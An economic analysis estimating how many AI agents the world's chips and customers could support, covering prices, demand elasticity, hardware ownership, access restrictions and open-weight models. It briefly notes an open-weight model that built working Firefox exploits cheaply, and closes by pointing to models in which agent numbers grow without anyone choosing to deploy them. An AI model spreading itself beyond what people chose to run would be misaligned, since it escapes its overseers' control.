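TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Roodman and Bye measured the cost of a fixed level of performance, not the average price that customers pay. Customers can respond to lower prices by buying better models. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the median intelligence score of the models in use, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 in 2025, according to a passage quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*. Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, an abstract of a talk on related research, reports that average prices weighted by usage stayed relatively flat while the price per unit of intelligence fell.

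Customers can also give agents longer tasks. Suppose the price of a given ability falls 13-fold. If a customer then switches to a model that costs five times as much per token as the cheapest adequate one, and gives it tasks that need 2.6 times as many tokens, each task costs the same as before.

Costs can rise faster than task length because agents fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in each hour and completes a certain task half the time. It would complete a task three times as long only one time in eight. Each attempt would take three times as much computing, and the user would need eight attempts on average instead of two, so each success would cost 12 times as much, enough to cancel nearly a year of falling prices.

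The price of the model is also only part of what an agent costs. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, a reader called Mira argues that the cost of finished work includes retries, checking and a person's approval, and probably falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year. The threshold model's example supports this. Each attempt cost $3 and an employee spent $4 worth of time on instructions and checking, so a 13-fold price cut, from $3 to 23 cents, reduces the total only from $7 to $4.23. For the task where a mistake would cost $200, the success rate at which the agent becomes worthwhile falls only from 86% to 85%. So for work where mistakes are expensive, better reliability would attract far more firms than lower prices.

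Another commenter, Nils Lehr, asks how much of the decline comes from AI companies selling at a loss. Subsidies don't increase the number of agents a chip can run, and prices would rise again if investors stopped funding the subsidies.

### A demand curve for agents

A common way to model the effect of price is

N = A × p^(−e)

The number of agents that people deploy at price p is N = A × p^(−e), where A sets the size of the market. The elasticity, e, is roughly the percentage by which N rises when the price falls by 1%. Total spending is N × p, or A × p^(1−e), so a price cut increases spending only if e is greater than 1.

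The table shows how a tenfold price cut affects a market that starts with 100 million agents. The last column shows how the number of chips needed would change if the price fell because each agent used a tenth of the hardware.

| Elasticity | Increase in agents | New number of agents | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2-fold | 320 million | falls to 32% |
| 1 | 10-fold | 1 billion | none |
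| 2 | 100-fold | 10 billion | rises 10-fold |

If e is 2, making agents more efficient therefore increases the demand for chips. This is an example of the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If e is 0.5, the same improvement would leave two-thirds of the chips idle.

The elasticity e probably changes with price. If adults buy an agent whenever it costs at most 2% of their income, a price cut from $200 to $20 a month raises the share of buyers from 3% to 43%, which implies an elasticity of about 1.2. Another cut to $2 raises the share to 94%, an elasticity of only 0.34, because almost every adult then has an agent. Further growth would have to come from more agents per person. The elasticity also falls at lower prices in Wheeler and colleagues' survey, from about 1.1 between $250 and $60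 a month to 0.6 between $15 and $5.

The limit based on total income has an elasticity of 1, so cutting the price from $240 to $24 a year raises it from 10 billion agents to 100 billion. The limit stays valid as prices fall, as long as people don't start spending a larger share of their income.

### Measured elasticities

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues estimate the price elasticity of demand for language models from usage on Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter. Their preliminary short-run figures are just above 1, which they say suggests "limited scope for Jevons-Paradox effects". With an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold price cut would increase use 12.6-fold and spending by 26%.

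*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall. Firms with critical tasks keep paying for expensive models, while hobbyists and automated development pipelines move to cheap ones. The study also finds some evidence that very cheap, fast models led people to use more tokens in total. It infers inelastic demand partly from the heavy use of expensive models, which is weak evidence because those models are often better. People who pay more for a better model might still run far more agents if its price fell.

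Elasticities for single models can also be too high for a forecast of all agents, because when one model becomes cheaper, some of the users it gains come from its competitors. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) finds that some new models attracted new users, while others only took demand from rivals. A forecast of all agents needs the elasticity of the whole market, which excludes this switching.

Elasticity may well be higher in the long run than in the short run, since firms need time to redesign their work around cheap agents. But both studies measure tokens, and cheaper tokens can lead people to give each agent more context without running more agents. An elasticity of 1 is a reasonable starting point for a best guess. For an upper bound, 2 would be safer, though the supply ceiling will often be lower than the estimate it gives.

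Buyers' behaviour also makes the full 57-fold swing between models unlikely. Demirer and colleagues find that open models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same intelligence. Yet open models' share of tokens stays below 30%, according to a passage from their paper quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. But even a partial switch would change the count. If a tenth of the 33 million chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, they would support 190 million agents, more than the other nine-tenths could support on top models.

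### Whether customers could pay for the agents

Li and Bye calculate what the projected hardware would earn if only 20% of it served paying customers at current API prices. Their main estimate, for top models, implies $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. If leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Stewart's revenue figures are consistent with this, since $116 billion in October 2026 would grow at that rate to about $870 billion by then.

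Spending of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion would be 2.1% to 4.3% of the $122 trillion that the world's adults earn. Even the lower figure is slightly above the 2% limit used in the income example. If American companies paid for all of it, they would spend $26,000 to $53,000 a year for each of the country's 100 million knowledge workers.

However, the same method greatly overstates what existing hardware earns. It implies that each chip serving customers brings in $390,000 to $800,000 a year, or $45 to $92 an hour. At that rate, a fifth of the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2025 would earn $270 to $550 billion. Stewart's total of $116 billion is much lower, even though developers also had older chips and hardware installed during 2026. Google, which the total omits, would have to earn well over $100 billion from AI models to close the gap. More likely, customers pay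 less than list prices, chips spend time idle, or less than 20% of the hardware serves paying customers. The difference between $2.6 trillion and $1 trillion is therefore poor evidence that the hardware will go unused.

Under open access, the relevant price is also the running cost, which seems to be far lower than the API price. According to Epoch AI, AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. If that pays for about 13 million GB300-equivalents in 2026, as the sales trend suggests, each costs about $77,000 including its share of the data centre. Spread over four years, this comes to $2.20 an hour. Electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds roughly 10 cents an hour.

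| | Agents per chip | Cost of one agent-hour | Cost of one nonstop agent for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top models, API prices | 1 to 5 | $9 to $92 | $80,000 to $800,000 |
| Top models, running cost | 1 to 5 | $0.46 to $2.30 | $4,000 to $20,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, running cost | 57.5 | $0.04 | $350 |

These running costs are rough and leave out staff, repairs and model development. At these rates, running all 33 million chips would cost about $670 billion a year, which $1 trillion of revenue would cover. The projected hardware therefore looks affordable at cost, though not at API prices.

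The difference also matters for individual customers. Someone who pays $240 a year for an agent that works two hours a day pays 33 cents an hour. At cost, that more than covers DeepSeek V4 Pro but is slightly too little for even the lightest top model. At the lowest API price in the table, the same use of a top model would cost about $6,500 a year.

A forecaster can also divide total spending by the price per agent to get a limit on the number of agents. At API prices, $1 trillion would pay for only 1 to 13 million nonstop sessions of top models. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) uses a similar method to estimate 6.8 million AI workers from about $90 billion of yearly AI revenue, or about $13,000 per worker per year. Its count is small because it is limited by what customers pay today, so it can't serve as an upper bound for a date when prices are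 lower or budgets are larger.

Cutting prices may not raise revenue. With an elasticity of 1.1, prices would have to fall about 14,000-fold to raise revenue from $1 trillion to $2.6 trillion. With an elasticity of 2, a 2.6-fold cut would be enough, but developers would have to run nearly seven times as many agents. If the measured elasticities are right, most revenue growth has to come from a larger A, as better models attract new customers and can do new kinds of work.

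### Glut or shortage

Li and Bye say their key uncertainty is whether demand will grow fast enough to prevent the new hardware from producing a glut of agents. In May 2026, Epoch AI had warned of the opposite problem, a "compute crunch", because demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold.

Epoch AI based its growth figure on the tokens that Google processes and on the newsletter Exponential View's estimate of the total for all providers. It estimated the level of demand from heavy users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily matched these heavy users, the world would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens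 per second. At the end of 2025, NVIDIA's newest chips could produce about 6 billion per second with prompts of 25,000 tokens.

At Epoch AI's growth rates, demand would exceed what those chips can supply between May 2026 and early 2029, depending on where in the range it started. Using Li's more recent finding that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year moves the dates to between July 2026 and spring 2030. So the evidence for a crunch is also consistent with several years of spare capacity. But with 128,000-token prompts, the chips could produce only 500 million tokens per second, so demand from coding agents may already have exceeded supply.

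Token counts are an imperfect measure of demand, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Nobody outside the companies knows which models produced the tokens, and longer prompts increase the total without adding agents. Revenue gives a different estimate. If the elasticity is close to 1, price changes have little effect on revenue, so fivefold annual revenue growth means that demand at a constant price also grows about fivefold a year. That is only slightly faster than the 4.6-fold growth in capacity, so a small error in either number could change the forecast from a shortage to a surplus.

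Most of the evidence for 2026 points to a shortage of AI chips. Anthropic reduced usage quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to work at other times. In November, Epoch AI still said that demand for AI chips exceeded supply. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicted in May that chips would probably be scarce for another 12 to 18 months while manufacturers built new plants. On that forecast, the shortage would end between May and November 2027, when the last of the chips in Li and Bye's projection are shipping.

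Goldman Sachs also expects token use to grow 24-fold by 2030, or about 2.2-fold a year. If capacity grew 3.4-fold a year over the same four years, it would increase 134-fold. A current shortage of capacity could therefore become a surplus before 2030, even on the forecast of a bank that is optimistic about AI spending.

In a shortage, the price of top models rises, and Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller ones. The number of agents could then keep growing quickly, because each small model takes up little hardware. In a glut, companies that have already paid for their chips would do better to run them at any price above the cost of electricity and upkeep than to leave them idle. Electricity for a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent costs about a fifth of a cent an hour, so a glut that ruined investors could bring the number of deployed agents closer to the supply ceiling than a boom would.

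## How the estimate changes with access

A cap on sessions or an identity check stops some people from running agents, but the world's chips could still run just as many agents. A forecaster who drops the open-access assumption must therefore determine which limit each restriction lowers.

| Restriction | Ceiling it lowers | Factor it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on agents per account | Demand | Agents per adopter (k) |
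| Vetting of users | Demand | Market size (M) |
| Ban on users in a region | Demand | Market size (M) |
| Ban on running the model in a region | Supply | Number of chips (C) |
| Model kept for internal use | Both | Market size (M) and number of chips (C) |
| Hardware limited to one company's | Supply | Number of chips (C) |

A restriction reduces the number of agents only if it lowers the smaller of the two ceilings or pushes the larger one below it. In the income example, customers wanted about 190 million concurrent sessions, but by Stewart's range the chips could run at most 170 million agents on top models. A vetting rule that turned away a tenth of the customers would cut demand to about 171 million, which is still more than the chips could run.

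### Caps, vetting and regional limits

Suppose 990 customers run one agent each and ten others run 1,000 each. A cap of ten agents per account affects only 1% of the customers but reduces the total number of agents from 10,990 to 1,090.

A cap has less effect on a worldwide upper bound. If all 5.2 billion adults ran two agents nonstop, they would need 10.4 billion concurrent sessions, more than five times as many as the projected chips could run with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A cap would lower the bound only if it held the average adult below about nine hours of agent time a day. Some developers impose caps because they are short of chips, and removing such a cap changes who gets the agents without adding any.

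Vetting can restrict one version of a model while leaving another open to everyone. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, but organisations must apply for Mythos through a verification programme for cybersecurity or the life sciences. A forecast of Mythos agents should therefore start from the number of approved organisations. The vetting hardly changes the total number of agents, because everyone else can run the same model as Fable.

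Fable's safeguards probably don't change the estimate much either. When Anthropic first split the model in this way in June 2026, it gave Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards took effect in less than 5% of sessions on average. When they did, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, so the agent kept running but was less capable for part of its work. The 5% excludes people who never started a session because they expected the safeguards to get in their way.

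The effect of a regional limit depends on whether it applies to users or to hardware, because someone in one country can use a chip in another. Roughly a fifth of the world's adults live in China. If the same share of them can afford agents as elsewhere, a ban on users in China would remove about 440 million of the 2.2 billion buyers in the income example. A ban on running the model in China would have a much smaller effect. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes an analysis of customs records that found that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

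If governments allowed top models to run only in the United States, and new chips kept going to the same places, the supply ceiling for those models would fall from 30–170 million agents to about 22–122 million. Customers abroad could still use them over the internet.

### Models kept inside the company

Keeping a model internal lowers the ceilings on both supply and demand, but it can lower the demand ceiling much further. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had hardware equivalent to about 700,000 GB300s, which could run 0.7 to 3.5 million agents on a top model at one to five agents per chip. This range is probably too high, because much of the total came from older chips, which can run far fewer agents than expected from their arithmetic speed.

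In August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used the equivalent of about three-quarters of a nonstop agent session per person. If all 5,000 employees of a company used agents at that rate, they would run about 3,700 sessions, around half a percent of what 700,000 chips could run at one agent each. But a few researchers could start a project that fills every chip the company has, so for an internal model, the developer's hardware is a safer upper bound than usage per employee.

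Estimates of internal agents are also hard to check, because these agents don't appear in sales figures or in the usage figures for public products. A forecaster who relies on those figures will count too few agents.

### Who holds the hardware

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If chips start running three months after they are sold, about 16 million were running by then. The table compares this total with the estimates for five leading developers in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

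| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.1 million | 38% |

If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the five developers had about half. The figures for Google and Meta are the least certain, because neither company says how much of its hardware goes to its AI lab.

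Epoch AI suggests that companies already use the other chips for smaller developers' models, open-weight models, video generation, biology, robotics and social media recommendation systems. Recommendation systems and other core business take up roughly half of Meta's AI hardware. Anyone who wanted to use these chips for agents would have to pay the owners more than they earn from the current uses.

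Cloud companies own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and large blocks of it can move quickly from one developer to another. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2, which SpaceX's own AI lab had been using. A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that a developer will still be limited to its present hardware in a year or two.

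The largest developers are also getting a bigger share of the world's computing power. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In an example from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total, which would give them 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

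If a restriction is based on nationality, the estimate depends on whether it applies to a chip's location or its owner. About 10% of AI computing power has ended up in China, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a company may also build data centers outside its home country.

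No small group of sites holds most of the hardware. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centers were operating or under construction in July 2026. Their combined capacity, including the unfinished sites, equaled about 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide, so the share already running must have been smaller.

### Closed and open-weight models compared

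A forecaster can combine these shares with Li and Bye's October estimates to compare three cases at the end of 2027: a closed model on its developer's servers, a closed model on all suitable hardware, and an open-weight model that anyone can host. In the table, the developer has 10% to 15% of the chips, OpenAI's estimated share at the end of 2025. The table also includes a hypothetical fourth case in which DeepSeek keeps its weights private.

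| Model | On one developer's servers | On all suitable hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Closed top models | 3 to 26 million | 30 to 170 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 190 to 290 million, if its weights were private | 1.9 billion, with open weights |

The open-weight total is about 70 to 600 times the number of agents that could run on a closed top model using only its developer's servers. Most of this difference arises because DeepSeek V4 Pro needs much less hardware per agent. Wider access, meaning the move from one developer's servers to all the hardware, multiplies the number by 7 to 10 for either model. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5, the projected chips could still run only 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents.

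If one developer's computing power grew a third faster than the world's for two years, its share of the world total would rise to 18–27% by the end of 2027. It could then run 5 to 45 million agents on top models.

Closed models run on some hardware that their developers don't control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude from their own data centers, and Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models this way. But every copy runs under an agreement with the developer, so a closed model would run on all suitable hardware only if its developer licensed it to every hardware owner or rented the chips itself.

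Public weights make the most difference to a developer with little hardware. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese labs, especially startups, as short of computing power because of American export controls and limited capital. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even if DeepSeek had every chip in China, it could run only about 190 million V4 Pro agents. Because it publishes the weights, hosts outside China can run an additional nine times that number.

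Stricter export controls would therefore do little to reduce the number of agents running on Chinese models outside China, though they could affect later forecasts if they slowed the development of better open-weight models. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* calls for such controls to keep American models ahead. Anthropic competes with the labs it wants to restrict.

### The objection to *Counting AGIs*

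The post *Counting AGIs* estimated how many copies of the first AGI could run soon after its developer built it. A commenter asked how long the model would stay on that developer's hardware. The weights might leak, a competitor might build something similar, or the developer might earn so much per chip that it could outbid other customers for far more chips. Once the weights are public, most of the world's hardware counts toward the estimate.

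The authors agreed that it would be interesting to extend the estimate to most of the world's hardware, or to a large part of what China or the United States and its allies have. But they thought the earlier period could last a long time, because a government might pause AI development, companies might hold back under their own safety commitments, or a war over Taiwan might cut off the chip supply. The commenter replied that these events would mostly delay the next model or the next chips, and wouldn't stop anyone from running an existing model on existing chips.

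To account for competitors, the authors suggested multiplying the estimate by the number of leading AGI projects, which was two or three in their examples. They also expected long-term contracts to tie up some of the world's computing power, so that even a very profitable developer couldn't get it all at once. Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI cites a source that describes five-year cloud contracts as typical, but Anthropic's deal with SpaceX shows that a developer with enough money can quickly rent a large data center from a rival.

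The disagreement changes the result by less than tenfold. If the first AGI's developer had OpenAI's share of the world's hardware, using all the world's hardware would multiply the count by 7 to 10, compared with the authors' factor of 2 or 3. The post's narrower count is reasonable for the first months after a breakthrough, but an upper bound under open access has to include all suitable hardware, as the commenter argues.

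### Why free weights do not mean free agents

A model's weights can be free to download, but the chips to run it cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

Hosting a large model for one person is especially wasteful. Kimi K2.6's weights alone need the memory of at least two GB300s. In August 2025, a GB300 rented for about $3.96 an hour, according to price surveys that Epoch AI cites. At that price, renting two would cost about $69,000 a year, even if they ran only one agent. A hosting company that filled its chips, with 57.5 DeepSeek V4 Pro agents on each chip, would pay about 7 cents per agent-hour at the same rent, or about $600 a year for an agent running nonstop.

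Most people who want an open-weight agent will pay a hosting company to run it. The host can set a price, cap usage or refuse customers, as a closed developer can, but it can't stop a competitor from offering the same model on better terms. Spreading chips across too many hosts can lower the maximum number of agents. A thousand small hosts with half-used chips would run fewer agents than one large host with the same total number of chips, because each small host needs its own copy of the weights and has fewer user requests to batch together.

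In a shortage, the price also depends on what other customers would pay for the chips. From October 2026, Google is renting about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per chip-hour. That is five times the $2.30 running cost estimated earlier. At this rent, a DeepSeek V4 Pro agent would cost 20 cents an hour, or $1,750 a year if it ran nonstop. The deal may cover more than bare chips, so $11.50 is a high estimate of the market price.

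Limited power could reduce the supply ceiling further. Each GB300 needs about 2.2 kilowatts, not counting cooling, based on Epoch AI's figures for server power and overhead. The 33 million chips behind the estimate of 1.9 billion agents would need 73 gigawatts, compared with the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The AgentPerf results implied only 31 gigawatts, so the benchmark probably leaves out some of the equipment around the chips. If data centers had 40 gigawatts available, they could run 18 million of the chips, enough for about 1 billion agents.

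Publishing weights does not relieve this limit. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) identify grid capacity, permits and political opposition as obstacles to building data centers in the United States, where most of the chips have been going.

### Restricted releases and open-weight alternatives

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced in November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. This delay restricts Anthropic's own staff, whereas access rules normally apply to customers.

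The pause doesn't lower the supply ceiling, because the chips can run models that Anthropic has already released. It lowers demand only to the extent that a new model would have attracted more work. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model. If the company used the spare chips to serve customers in the meantime, the delay would slightly increase the number of agents that could run.

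While Anthropic is restricting its newest models, American firms are using more Chinese open-weight ones. Two Republican committee chairs in the US House of Representatives published a report on this trend in November, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. Startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Users include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. In May, Epoch AI had already suggested that demand for open-weight models might be surging. Neither source gives a number of agents.

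The committee chairs see the trend as a security risk and want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Such a rule would remove some customers for these models, but it wouldn't affect the supply ceiling, since hosts could still run the models for everyone else.

Restricting the most capable models could raise the total number of agents. If a firm switches from a top model to DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware can run at least 11 times as many agents. So far the pause gives firms little reason to switch, since Anthropic still sells its released models and its competitors can release new ones. But OpenAI also wants to pace development, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Brookings puts China's top models several months or more behind America's. If all the leading American developers held back new models for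 longer than that gap, the best model available to most firms might be an open-weight one.

Open-weight models also weaken vetting for particular kinds of work. In the November 11 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos for cybersecurity, but that doesn't limit how many agents do such work with other models.

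### The assumption that people deploy every agent

The supply and demand ceilings both assume that a person or organisation chooses to deploy each agent, whatever the access rules. Population models, such as the one in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), let the number of agents change without that choice.
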